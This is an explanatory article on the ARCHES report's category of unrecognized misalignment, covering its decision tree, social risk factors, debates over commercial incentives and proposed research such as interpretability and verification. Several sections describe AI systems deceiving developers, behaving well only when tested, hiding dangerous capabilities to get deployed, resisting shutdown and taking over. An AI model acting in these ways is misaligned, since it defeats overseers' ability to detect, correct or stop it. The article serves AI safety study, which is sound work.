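# Unrecognized misalignment: the ARCHES risk of deploying AI whose misalignment goes unnoticed

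## What ARCHES means by unrecognized misalignment

Unrecognized misalignment is a way the makers of an AI system could cause human extinction by mistake. They wrongly believe the system is safe and deploy it, and nobody can stop it. The term comes from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a report by Andrew Critch and David Krueger on how technical AI research bears on human survival. Critch was a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and Krueger worked at Mila, a machine learning institute in Montreal. They wrote for AI researchers who already had some interest in preventing extinction. The report sets out the ways AI could cause extinction, without trying to prove that this is likely, and then considers how each of 29 areas of research, or "directions", might help and what harm it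 might do.

Critch and Krueger focus on extinction rather than catastrophe in general because extinction is a relatively concrete outcome and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad. They thought the AI systems of their day posed no risk of extinction, so their definitions describe hypothetical systems. On the web page for *ARCHES*, Critch calls the work "very far from an authoritative or final statement".

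### Prepotent and misaligned

The classification rests on a property that Critch and Krueger call prepotence. A prepotent system is one that, if deployed, would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions. No group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if all its members suddenly agreed that they should. Merely changing the character of the transformation does not count as stopping it.

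The first condition corresponds roughly to what the funder Open Philanthropy has called transformative AI, so prepotent AI is transformative AI that people cannot stop. Neither condition mentions intelligence, whereas the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term superintelligence means an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Prepotence is a weaker requirement, and CHAI's announcement, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"* (2020), describes it as likely to arrive earlier. Critch and Krueger name several capabilities that might each be enough for prepotence. A system might outdo all the world's top scientists and engineers together. It might copy itself and consume resources too fast for civilization to respond, much as a virus can kill a large animal without being smarter than it, by getting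 past its immune system. Or it might persuade nations to hand over control of what they own.

Critch and Krueger define a prepotent system as misaligned if deploying it would bring about conditions in which the human species cannot survive. They call such a system a misaligned prepotent AI, or MPAI, and treat "unsurvivable AI" as a synonym, since humanity could survive a system that people could stop.

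ARCHES uses "misalignment" much more narrowly than usual. Alignment ordinarily means getting an AI system to behave well by the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole, and researchers now readily call a model misaligned if it lies to its users or cheats on a task. Such behavior is not enough to count as misalignment in ARCHES. A prepotent system that keeps people alive in misery does not count either, because Critch and Krueger deliberately leave out futures in which humans exist without flourishing. They draw the line at survival because there is no agreed standard of good behavior for a system that serves many people with different values, but hardly anyone disputes that an uninhabitable Earth would be a failure. They grant that other contexts may call for another threshold.

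If system A builds system B, and B makes the Earth unsurvivable, ARCHES leaves open whether A brought that about under its definition. The answer matters for what developers could be expected to notice. Depending on it, a team that examined A with great care but never thought about B may have deployed an MPAI.

### When a deployment counts

ARCHES defines an MPAI deployment event as one in which either an MPAI is deployed or a system already in use becomes an MPAI, so the event can come after a product's release. It defines transformative and prepotent deployment events in the same way. Every MPAI is prepotent and every prepotent AI is transformative, so the events can only occur in the order transformative, prepotent, MPAI, though they may coincide. For example, a system could be released as an ordinary product, become transformative, then prepotent, and only after that misaligned.

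After a transformative event, people may still be able to undo the change. After a prepotent event, they can no longer stop it, though they may have some power to channel it. After an MPAI event, they cannot prevent extinction. This is why every definition that follows depends on what the developers recognized *beforehand*. In most engineering, people discover in use the faults that inspection missed, and repair them. Discovering misalignment in use is too late, unless it happens while people can still influence where the already unstoppable system goes.

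### The decision tree

Critch and Krueger sort MPAI deployment events into five types, which they call Tier 1 risks. They classify each case with a decision tree, a fixed series of questions about the developers, and stop at the first question that settles the type.

At the first branch of the tree, an event is classified as type 1a, uncoordinated MPAI development, if no single team was primarily responsible for developing the MPAI. In the ARCHES example, Group A deploys a powerful system for managing machine learning projects online, which is not prepotent because it lacks one key cognitive ability. At about the same time, Group B independently releases an open-source algorithm. Group A's system learns of the algorithm, uses it to acquire the missing ability, and becomes prepotent, though nobody has tried to align the result. Critch and Krueger add that type 1a may also be the better label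 when developers are too badly coordinated to clearly agree on whether their technology is prepotent or misaligned. Critch has a related worry. According to the notes for a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, Critch thinks existential risk is most likely to come from the side effects of many AI systems and stakeholders competing with one another.

If instead one team was responsible, the event is type 1b, unrecognized prepotence, if before the technology was both deployed and prepotent, the team failed to recognize that it was or would become prepotent. The team may never have assessed the system's power, or may have assessed it wrongly. It may also have released a harmless system and then failed to notice that it was becoming prepotent.

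In type 1c, unrecognized misalignment, a team recognizes that the technology is prepotent but fails to recognize, before it is both deployed and misaligned, that it is or will become misaligned.

If the developers recognized that the system was both prepotent and misaligned, the type of risk depends on whether they consented to its deployment. Deployment without their permission is type 1d, involuntary MPAI deployment, which covers accidental release, theft by hackers or an armed group, and a running system that escapes on its own. Deployment with their permission is type 1e, voluntary MPAI deployment, which Critch and Krueger attribute to people who are indifferent to human survival, who hope to use the technology as a threat, or who were persuaded by a morally confused argument.

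ARCHES apparently counts developers as having recognized that a system is prepotent or misaligned even if they only suspect it. The team in the main example of 1c realizes "or suspects" that its system is prepotent, and one of the teams under 1d only suspects that its technology is prepotent and misaligned. By that standard, developers who suspect misalignment and go ahead anyway belong under 1e, among the voluntary deployers, and cannot claim that they failed to notice. Critch and Krueger do not say how strong the suspicion has to be, which would matter a great deal in a real dispute over what a company knew.

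### Type 1c in its own words

In type 1c, as Critch and Krueger describe it, a team builds a system it knows or suspects to be prepotent and plans to use it to make some positive and permanent change in the world. The team overestimates how well aligned the system is, and so fails to see that it is or will become an MPAI. Critch and Krueger consider deception by the system itself an important way for this to happen. Avoiding the risk would take a rigorous scientific discipline for both aligning powerful systems and recognizing misalignment in systems already in use, including those able to deceive people systematically.

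The second part covers misalignment that may arise after release. Critch and Krueger give no example of this under 1c, but two of their examples under 1d also apply. In one, the developers fail to control how others interact with the technology after release, and those interactions turn it into an MPAI. In the other, the technology itself does not change, but a conflict between humans destroys resources or coordination and leaves humanity less able to withstand the system's effects. The system does not adjust, and an impact that people could have survived becomes unsurvivable. These count as involuntary deployments only because Critch and Krueger assume, for their examples of 1d, that the developers foresaw the event. If the developers knew that their system was prepotent but did not foresee the event, the same cases would be unrecognized misalignment. In the second example, an inspection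 of the system alone at release could have found nothing wrong, so the developers would have had to ask how the system would behave in a world less able to withstand its effects.

### What the order of the questions implies

Because the question about prepotence comes first, a case is type 1c only if one team was responsible and knew, or at least suspected, that nobody could stop its system. If the team missed both the prepotence and the misalignment, the event is type 1b.

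This makes 1c narrower than its name suggests. Read strictly, it covers only a team that knowingly gives up the power to correct its mistakes and relies on having made none. It excludes a company that releases a system without considering that it might be unstoppable, however wrong the company is about what the system will do. Such a company may well be wrong about that too. Critch and Krueger observe that unrecognized prepotence makes unrecognized misalignment more likely, since a team that misjudges a system's power will have planned its safety work on false assumptions. Many events classified under 1b therefore also involve misalignment that went unrecognized in the ordinary sense.

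The prose definition of 1c does not require that the developers knew the system was prepotent. It covers any MPAI deployment in which the developers failed to recognize the misalignment beforehand, so a team that missed both the prepotence and the misalignment would fall under both 1b and 1c. The category is applied even more loosely in the later chapters. The motivating scenarios for 15 of the 29 research directions include 1c, and 13 of those also include 1b. The exceptions are preference learning and corrigibility (a system's readiness to accept correction). Elsewhere, Critch and Krueger describe how many machines serving one owner could fail to coordinate and so pollute or overuse resources. They count this as 1c without asking whether the owner knew the machines were prepotent.

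The tree is the better guide for classifying a particular case, because the types are mutually exclusive only in the tree. The looser usage does little harm in a discussion of research, where a method that shows developers what their system will do could reveal either fault. Six cases show how the tree works in practice.

| Case | Type | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A team knows that nobody can stop its system and wrongly believes that people will survive it. | 1c | The team saw the prepotence and missed the misalignment. |
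| A team wrongly thinks that it can switch off a system that proves unsurvivable. | 1b | The team missed the prepotence, so the question of misalignment never comes up. |
| A team releases a system that it knows to be prepotent. The system later becomes misaligned, which the team did not foresee. | 1c | Misalignment after release counts in the same way as misalignment before it. |
| Thieves take and deploy a system that its developers know to be prepotent and misaligned. | 1d | The developers recognized both facts and did not consent. |
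| The products of two separate groups combine into an MPAI. | 1a | No single team was primarily responsible. |
| A company ships a chatbot that flatters its users, and nobody there notices the flattery. | None | The chatbot is not prepotent, so no MPAI deployment event has occurred. |

Mistaken trust in an off switch is hard to classify. In the tree it belongs under 1b, because developers who believe they can switch a system off believe that humans can stop it. But ARCHES uses a very similar example to illustrate a growth in 1c risk. It says that "just turn it off" works for simple machines, and that developers may wrongly trust it to work for a system that society depends on for its food, or for one that acts to prevent its own shutdown. The two classifications are consistent only if the developers had some other reason to think the system was prepotent.

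In the theft case, the thieves may have no idea what they have taken, but the tree classifies cases by the developers' knowledge, not that of whoever starts the machine. The chatbot is misaligned in the everyday sense, and its makers did fail to notice. Such a failure can help show how developers come to miss a fault, and Critch and Krueger expect some present-day safety problems to be relevant to existential ones. They also warn that a technique that works on present systems but fails on stronger ones could create false confidence.

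### Social conditions that feed it

Critch and Krueger describe four "Tier 2" risks that underlie the five types. These are hazardous social conditions that make an MPAI deployment more likely. They do not claim that the list is complete. Two of the four relate explicitly to 1c.

The unsafe development race, type 2a, is the more direct of the two. Two teams compete to build a powerful system, and the wealth or power that would go to the winner gives each a reason to take risks that society would consider irresponsible. Even a team that understands that alignment is hard may move people and money from safety work to capabilities, and it may then cut the checks that would have exposed a misaligned system. Critch and Krueger argue that a race raises the risk of all five types, first of all 1a, 1b and 1c. They cite Bostrom and a formal model of AI races by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in support.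 The mechanism is plausible, but their own argument is qualitative and doesn't estimate how much a race adds to the risk. Better methods for getting one system to serve one user could even intensify the race, by making competing institutions more willing to deploy.

Human enfeeblement, type 2c, works more slowly. If machines take over most labor, people may grow physically and mentally weaker, and weaker individuals and institutions may mismanage hazardous technologies. Critch and Krueger expect this to raise the risk of types 1a to 1d. It bears on 1c because people have to recognize misalignment, and they would do so less reliably as their abilities declined. There is less support for this effect than for the effect of races. Critch and Krueger propose tracking attention span, numeracy, working memory and similar traits so that a widespread decline would be noticed, but they concede that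 existing studies of how media technology affects health are mostly observational and make a poor basis for policy.

The remaining two conditions are less closely linked to 1c. Economic displacement of humans, type 2b, leads mainly to 1a, because an economy of autonomous corporations could become prepotent with nobody responsible for it as a whole. Impaired discussion of existential safety, type 2d, arises when false alarms, party politics, secrecy or an association with science fiction make the subject hard to raise. Critch and Krueger do not link it to any one Tier 1 type, but they note that it deprives individuals of the chance to improve their judgment by talking to others. A developer with a half-formed doubt about a system's alignment would need that chance.

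## Arguments for how developers could miss it, and how much it matters

A well-meaning team could overestimate how well aligned its system is, or a misaligned system could deceive its developers into believing it is safe. Critch and Krueger say little about either possibility under type 1c. They discuss deception mostly under unrecognized prepotence, and they cut a passage on human misjudgment before publication.

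### Overestimating a system's alignment

In the first route, developers give the system a goal that differs from what they want, and the difference stays hidden until the system acts on a large scale. This requires no special ability in the system. Critch and Krueger quote a 1960 example from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, in which an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity. The factory may bankrupt the owner with unsalable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier.

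*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of AI risks to society, describes a subtler case. A company trains an email assistant to suggest replies and counts each one a user sends as a success. Users send more of them when the assistant has made them nervous about giving offense, so training strengthens the advice that makes them nervous. It takes years for everyone to notice that people have become distrustful and easily offended. The company had tracked how much people used the assistant but not how it affected them, so its figures improved as the harm grew. The story is fictional and gives no idea how often this would happen, but it shows how a team could collect plenty of data and still miss the fault.

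The passage that Critch and Krueger cut dealt with the team's own judgment. Critch wrote it for a 2018 draft of ARCHES, arguing that without a mature science of alignment, developers would fall back on intuition when they interpreted their experiments. A prospective coauthor asked for its removal, fearing that AI researchers would be too unfamiliar with cognitive science. That person did not end up as an author, and Critch published the passage some years later. It covers five biases, which Critch chose because they had held up while many other findings in psychology were failing to replicate:

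- *Escalation of commitment*, or the sunk cost fallacy, is the tendency to put more into a failing course of action. A team whose system proves hard to align might persist with the design instead of switching to a safer one.
- *Mere exposure* makes people like a thing more as they encounter it more often. Developers might come to feel that a system is safe because they have worked with it for so long.
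- *Optimism bias* leads people to think they are less at risk than their peers. Developers might believe that their system is safer than others, or that it could harm some people but never themselves.
- *Illusion of control* is an exaggerated expectation of personal success. It is especially relevant to prepotent systems, which by definition people cannot control.
- *Scope insensitivity* means that intuitive valuations hardly respond to orders of magnitude. Critch notes that it could make people overestimate a catastrophic risk as well as underestimate it.

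The evidence Critch cites is uneven. For mere exposure, Critch cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) of 208 experiments from 1968 to 1987, and for the illusion of control, one of 53 experiments from 29 articles. The two meta-analyses cited for optimism bias are less direct. One is about its relation to perceived control, and the other is about whether people who feel at risk are more likely to get vaccinated. For escalation, Critch cites literature reviews and a cross-cultural study of software projects, which is the closest of all this research to AI development.

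Later work supports some of these effects better than others. In 2014 the Many Labs project, which repeated 13 classic and recent experiments in 36 samples of participants, reproduced a sunk cost effect. Simona Stefan and Daniel David again found an illusion of control in a 2013 meta-analysis. For mere exposure, Matthew Montoya and colleagues reported in 2017 that liking rises with the first exposures and then falls, so an engineer who has used a system every day for a year may be well past the peak. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that the usual way of measuring optimism bias can make unbiased people look optimistic. Scope insensitivity was contested from the start. Richard Carson argued in a 1997 review, which Critch cites, that most surveys find that people value a larger good more highly.

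Most of this research tested students or members of the public, often on gambles, pictures or health risks. The results make it reasonable to expect that AI developers share these tendencies to some degree, since nothing about their training obviously removes them. But these studies don't measure how large the resulting error would be in a team with test results, outside reviewers and colleagues who disagree. Such a team might correct one member's optimism, or it might fail to because everyone in it shares the same deadline and hopes.

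### Being deceived by the system

According to the 2018 draft, a system could trick its developers only if it had social acumen, meaning skill at understanding and influencing people, and a model of its own development process. It would have to recognize that people were assessing it, predict what behavior would reassure them, and behave that way for as long as it mattered. The draft adds that designers could build in these abilities, or a selection process could favor them.

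Critch and Krueger describe two ways a system could come to hide dangerous capabilities, and both apply equally to misalignment. In the first, selection favors systems that happen to conceal what people would consider dangerous. In the second, a system that can plan and reason about people learns to get around the measures meant to prevent its deployment, because deployment helps it achieve its assigned objective. They point out that neither description requires attributing intentions to the system.

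A hypothetical example shows how selection could lead developers to miss misalignment. Suppose they train 1,000 versions of a system, of which 100 are misaligned, and 5 of those 100 happen to behave well whenever anyone tests them. The developers discard the 95 that fail. Misalignment falls from 10% of the versions to about 0.6%, a real improvement, but the tests cannot detect any of the misaligned versions that remain. If the developers then use the test results to train the next generation, they may also reward whatever made those 5 look safe.

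A milder form of deception does not require the system to understand how its developers work. Critch and Russell note that a system trained entirely on user feedback might earn good ratings partly by tricking users into thinking it is more helpful than it is. This only requires that misleading answers sometimes get higher ratings than honest ones.

At least one of the abilities in the 2018 draft has since appeared. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports on a lecture by Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and previously led alignment research at OpenAI. Christiano said that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested, and that they already adjust their behavior to what they think the evaluator is looking for. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It weakens the evidence that a team gets from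 a good test result, but it doesn't prove that a system has a goal to hide. Experiments on hidden objectives address that question more directly.

### The Human Fragility Argument

Missing the misalignment of a prepotent system is fatal by definition. The Human Fragility Argument concerns how likely such a system is to be misaligned in the first place. Critch and Krueger build it up as follows:

1. Humans can live only in a narrow range of physical conditions. They need oxygen, liquid water, complex digestible food, and suitable temperature, pressure and radiation levels, and many compounds are toxic to them. Machines can already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars.
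2. A prepotent system, by definition, changes the Earth on a global scale, and people cannot stop it.
3. Many kinds of change, if they continued for long enough, would violate at least one of the conditions for survival. Any particular route to extinction is unlikely, but there are so many that the chance of *some* route is much higher.
4. An "arbitrarily generated" prepotent system would therefore most likely be unsurvivable, just as an arbitrarily generated planet would be.
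5. So if people deploy a prepotent system without any effort to make it safe, the result is likely to be unsurvivable. More and better coordinated effort would lower the risk, but without a rigorous theory of global human safety, it is hard to tell by how much.

The third step is about probability. If a system had an independent 2% chance of violating each of 50 conditions, its chance of violating at least one would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. These figures are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. A system that reliably avoided harming people would tend to respect all 50 conditions together, and the chance of violating at least one could then be close to 2%.

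The fourth step is weak because nobody plans to deploy an arbitrarily generated system. Developers train systems to be useful to people, who have to be alive to use them. The conclusion covers only systems that nobody has tried to make safe, but a type 1c team has tried and believes it succeeded. The argument alone therefore doesn't show that a type 1c system would probably be fatal.

Critch and Krueger recognize this problem. They write that the answer depends on the distribution from which the system comes, which in turn depends on how much effort humanity puts into safety. They decline to estimate the risk, and cite two conflicting bodies of research. Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" predicts that complex, tightly coupled systems will fail catastrophically by default. Studies of highly reliable organizations suggest that well-managed hazardous systems can run for decades without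 incident, though a prepotent system would have to do so indefinitely.

There are still reasons to doubt that ordinary training would be enough. The air stays breathable throughout a system's training, so training may never penalize an action that would eventually make it unbreathable. The email assistant shows how a system can meet its measured target while harming the people it serves. And humans, who need a habitable Earth themselves, have already changed it in ways that Critch and Krueger think could destroy the species as a side effect. These points show that a trained system could be unsurvivable, but not that most would be. Much depends on whether a system's faults are small and scattered or come from a basic disregard for human survival.

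### Would commercial incentives solve it?

In the 2020 Future of Life Institute interview, Critch said he worried more about many competing systems than about a single misaligned one, partly because industry has little incentive to prevent the side effects of the competing ones. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) argued that companies cannot sell systems that are unreliable or that misread their customers, so they will work on those problems anyway. He therefore gave research on learning human preferences, and on robustness to unfamiliar conditions, only 1 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety. Interpretability, which helps people understand how a system works, got 8. He expected that progress in the low-scoring areas would mainly speed up the release of powerful systems, leaving less time to agree on treaties.

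The post also includes a calculation for a million operations in which people delegate tasks to AI systems or deploy them in new settings. To be even 55% sure that none of these operations leads to extinction, one would have to be about 99.99994% sure of each, on average. Critch uses this to argue for studying how the whole collection of systems behaves. It is also a reason to worry about single systems, since even a very low rate of missed misalignment could add up over enough deployments.

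Christiano replied that the argument seemed to assume that companies release a product once its reliability reaches a fixed level. If they weigh reliability against speed, for instance, better methods would make the product more reliable and its release earlier. Critch confirmed the assumption, saying that reliability matters so much in real deployments that one can treat it as roughly the only factor. On that view, better methods make the release earlier without making the released product more reliable.

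Neither position settles the question for type 1c, because a company can act only on the reliability it observes, and market pressure works on faults that customers, reviewers or courts notice. A commenter named Nisan made a related objection under Critch's post. Nisan wrote that the argument would be convincing if products that passed internal review and did not immediately lead to lawsuits were aligned enough to avoid ending the world, but did not believe they would be. The clearest case is a system that deceives its developers, since it could pass the review and please its customers until it was too late. Krueger also disagreed with Critch, and expected that economic incentives would not solve the problem of aligning one system with one user well enough or soon enough.

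Christiano also questioned whether harms from many systems need a separate technical solution, since firms and governments could use aligned systems, and such systems could represent people in markets and democracies. Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful assistant does not automatically make society safer and may hasten a destructive outcome. Critch therefore wanted systems that fit into society, with workings outsiders can inspect and benefits they can verify.

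Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that companies have strong incentives to align their systems. For that reason, he put the risk of an existential catastrophe from failed alignment at 10%, assuming no extra work by people concerned with the long-term future. This is lower than some estimates but still far too high to ignore. In a comment on Critch's post, Shah was much more optimistic than Critch that ordinary governance would cope with the remaining problems. Both trusted incentives to some extent, but they disagreed about which danger would remain.

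By November 2026 Christiano had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and was giving much more urgent warnings. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto, by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the risk for the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). These are one expert's judgments, but Christiano has worked on the problem for years, and the warnings suggest that incentives had not solved it by then.

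The takeover Christiano describes comes close to prepotence, but he allowed that people could survive it. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, either during the transition or soon afterwards if humanity could not maintain a habitable environment. The second possibility is similar to the one in the Human Fragility Argument.

Not every such takeover would involve *unrecognized* misalignment, either. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarizes an interview in which Christiano said that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Developers who accept that estimate have good reason to suspect misalignment, so if they deploy such a system and it proves unsurvivable, the event is type 1e. Type 1c applies to developers who wrongly think their approach has worked despite those odds.

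### The same cases in Critch's later taxonomies

Critch has since published two more classifications, and neither keeps type 1c separate. Critch and Russell's covers any society-scale harm, so it doesn't require the system to be unstoppable. Its nearest equivalent to type 1c is Type 3, "worse than expected", in which the creators expect a major impact but no substantial risk to society, as with the email assistant. Unrecognized prepotence roughly corresponds to Type 2, "bigger than expected". Creators who foresee the harm but don't intend it fall under Type 4, "willful indifference".

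*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies events that kill all or almost all humans by whether anyone intended the killing and, if so, whether it was states, institutions, individuals or AI itself. Unlike the ARCHES classification, this one does not consider what the developers knew, so the cases ARCHES groups under 1c fall into different categories depending on what the system was trying to do.

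| Case, assuming that everyone dies | ARCHES | TASRA | 2025 taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team overestimates the alignment of a system it knows to be prepotent, and the system makes the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect. | 1c | Type 3 | Unintentional |
| A system that its team knows to be prepotent convinces the team that it is aligned, then sets out to kill people. | 1c | Type 3 | Intentional, by AI |
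| A team suspects that its prepotent system is misaligned and deploys it for profit, with no wish to kill anyone. | 1e | Type 4 | Unintentional, unless the AI intends to kill |

Critch and Tsimerman illustrate unintentional omnicide with an economy in which robots gradually displace people, until solar panels cover the farmland and most of the remaining humans starve. No single team is responsible, so in ARCHES this would be type 1a. Their story of intentional killing by AI involves a mistake closer to 1c. A social media system has learned to want to survive by imitating humans, though most people assume it has no goals of its own, and it obtains the code of a more general system to protect itself. Its makers seem to have missed its power as well as its goals, though, so under the ARCHES decision tree it would probably be type 1b.

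## The research ARCHES proposes against it

Critch and Krueger devote most of ARCHES to 29 research directions that could reduce these risks. They do not rank the directions, and they warn that some may conflict with others.

### How the directions fit together

Critch and Krueger treat the use of AI as delegation, in which people hand a task to one or more systems. They sort the research directions first by how many human stakeholders and AI systems are involved, and each label lists the humans before the systems. Directions 1 to 12 concern single/single delegation, where one person, or an institution united enough to act as one, relies on one system. Directions 13 to 20 concern single/multi delegation, 21 to 25 multi/single, and 26 to 29 multi/multi.

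ARCHES sorts the research within each group by three human abilities. *Comprehension* is understanding how a system works and what it will do. *Instruction* is conveying to the system what it should do. *Control* is keeping or regaining command of a situation when the other two fail, for example by shutting the system down. A chief executive likewise needs to understand how an employee works, explain tasks to them, and revoke their building access if things go badly wrong.

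Progress in comprehension should help with instruction, and progress in both should help with control. Research on one person and one system should also help with larger groups. Deployment can have the opposite effect, for example if a company sells millions of copies of a reliable assistant before anyone has studied how they interact.

Fifteen directions have a motivation that names type 1c.

| No. | Direction | What it could contribute |
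|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transparency and explainability | Developers can inspect a system and predict its behavior before deployment. |
| 2 | Calibrated confidence reports | Developers get a trustworthy probability that a system is aligned. |
| 4 | AI-assisted deliberation | Overseers reason better about a system and overlook less. |
| 6 | Preference learning | A system learns what people want beyond their literal commands. |
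| 9 | Generalizable shutdown and handoff | People can safely take over from a malfunctioning system. |
| 10 | Corrigibility | A system does not resist shutdown or correction. |
| 12 | Generative models of open-source equilibria | Researchers learn whether a system could deceive people who can inspect it. |
| 13 | Rigorous coordination models | Researchers can prove theorems about the safety of groups of systems. |
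| 14 | Interpretable machine language | People can understand messages between systems. |
| 15 | Relationship taxonomy and detection | Developers notice conflicts or coalitions forming among systems. |
| 16 | Interpretable hierarchical reporting | AI "middle managers" write reports that people can check. |
| 17 | Hierarchical human-in-the-loop learning | People at each level of a hierarchy answer the systems' questions. |
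| 18 | Purpose inheritance | Systems built by AI still serve human survival. |
| 19 | Human-compatible ethics learning | Norms such as loyalty or reciprocity offer another route to alignment. |
| 28 | Reimplementation security | Careless outsiders cannot easily turn a safe system into an unsafe one. |

All but one of the 15 involve a single stakeholder, which fits the assumption in type 1c that one team is responsible. But this is partly because Critch and Krueger justify most of the later directions by goals such as collaborative governance, and seldom mention risk types. Direction 21, on private meetings for a system's overseers, does not name 1c, but its main example is clearly relevant. In it, a committee member suspects that the system is misaligned but hesitates to propose a shutdown because the system might find out and make shutdown harder.

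### Recognizing misalignment before deployment

Transparency and explainability (Direction 1) address the problem most directly. A system is transparent if people can inspect its inner workings, and explainable if they can find out what its decisions depend on. Critch and Krueger want developers to understand a powerful system well enough to determine, before deployment, that it is not both misaligned and prepotent. The methods available at the time fell far short of this. One explains a decision by finding the few input features that would most affect it if they changed slightly. That may help a bank see why a program rejected a loan application, but it doesn't show what the program would do in circumstances unlike any it has encountered.

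This research, usually called interpretability, is now a large field, but it has not reached that standard. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has contributors from leading AI companies and universities. Anthropic's interpretability team still says that nobody really knows how modern language models work inside. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind described a turn toward methods that researchers can test on practical safety tasks with today's models.

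Calibrated confidence reports (Direction 2) would quantify the remaining doubt. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the statements it considers 90% likely turn out to be true. Critch and Krueger suggest asking a calibrated system how likely it is that another system is aligned. This would first require a precise definition of misalignment.

A hypothetical example shows what such a report must take into account. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate systems are misaligned, and an audit flags 75% of the misaligned systems and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Now suppose the misaligned systems learn to deceive the auditors, so the audit flags only 20% of them.

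| | Without deception | With deception |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned systems that pass | 25 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Aligned systems that pass | 855 of 900 | 855 of 900 |
| Chance that a system that passes is misaligned | 25/880 = 2.8% | 80/935 = 8.6% |

With deception, a system that passes the audit still has an 8.6% chance of being misaligned, only slightly below the 10% that the developers would have assumed without the audit. Worse, the drop in flagged systems from 120 to 65 looks like good news. Developers who still believed in the 75% detection rate would infer that only about 21 of the 1,000 systems were misaligned, and would put the risk for a system that passed at about 0.6%.

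In an ordinary business, people can learn from experience that a forecaster is overconfident. Critch and Krueger imagine a salesman, Bob, who claims that each of certain investments has a more than 95% chance of doubling, although only 65% of them do. A customer can look up his record and discount his claims. Nobody has such a record for prepotent systems, so the customer's other adviser, Charlie, is a closer comparison. Because he has no track record, she has to judge his forecast by how he reached it, and she finds that he did almost no research.

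Language models can state how confident they are in their answers, but they often overstate it, according to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026). In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training cut a standard penalty for misplaced confidence from about 5.0 to 0.5 in Llama-3-8B, a small language model. But *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that models judge themselves less well when conditions change. A forecast about a prepotent system would concern conditions that no one has been able to test.

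Critch and Krueger also propose that a system act cautiously or shut down when it has low confidence in its own alignment. Calibration alone is not enough for this. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it does.

AI-assisted deliberation (Direction 4) is meant to improve the overseers' own thinking, including about arguments too complex for them to discover alone. In one proposal, by Paul Christiano, a person breaks a question into parts and consults helpers, who can break up their own parts and consult further helpers. The evidence for this direction was thin in 2020. Critch and Krueger cite early tests of Christiano's idea, and studies in which automated conversations based on cognitive behavioral therapy somewhat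 reduced psychological distress. Reducing distress is a very different task from helping an engineer detect a deceptive machine. Critch and Krueger also recognize that an executive who depends on advisers can be manipulated by them.

Direction 12 addresses the more basic question of whether a system could deceive developers who can inspect it. Classical game theory assumes that players' thoughts are private, while "open-source" game theory studies players who can partly or fully read one another's reasoning. Such players may have reason to think differently, as well as act differently. A proof that deception is impossible under these conditions would reassure Critch and Krueger.

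Programs that can inspect each other's code can cooperate where they otherwise might not. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players would both gain from cooperating, but each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. Both then cooperate, because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Roughly, if one can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then one can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it is provable, both programs can find a proof and cooperate, which makes it true. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable, so they cooperate. Critch proved a version of this in 2019 for programs with limited computing power.

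This does not settle the question about deception. The two programs can prove things about each other, but the developers of a neural network can see every number in it without knowing how those numbers work together. How much game theory can establish about the developers' position depends on how far transparency research gets.

### Why tests alone cannot suffice

ARCHES does not explicitly link type 1c to formal verification (Direction 3), which means proving mathematically that a system has a certain property. But the argument for formal verification applies to every method of recognizing misalignment. Nobody would want to deploy a system to find out whether it will overthrow human society. Engineers face a similar problem with bridges and rockets, so they test the parts and use physics to work out what the whole will withstand. For example, if one force stays below 100 newtons and another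 below 200, their sum stays below 300. Critch and Krueger add that writing out such an argument exposes the assumptions on which safety depends.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a proof can cover every input in a specified range, while a test covers only one. Verification software searches the range for a counterexample, an input for which the network's output lacks the desired property. If the software can establish that there is none, it has proved that the property holds for the whole range.

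Verifying large models is still out of reach. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) call neural network verification an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, and according to *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), existing tools can handle only networks far smaller than any modern general-purpose model. Checking a language model on every possible input is infeasible because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length (*From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, 2026). A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces already allows about 10^47 sequences of ten. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) pursues the more modest goal of rigorously limiting how often a model can be expected to behave unsafely.

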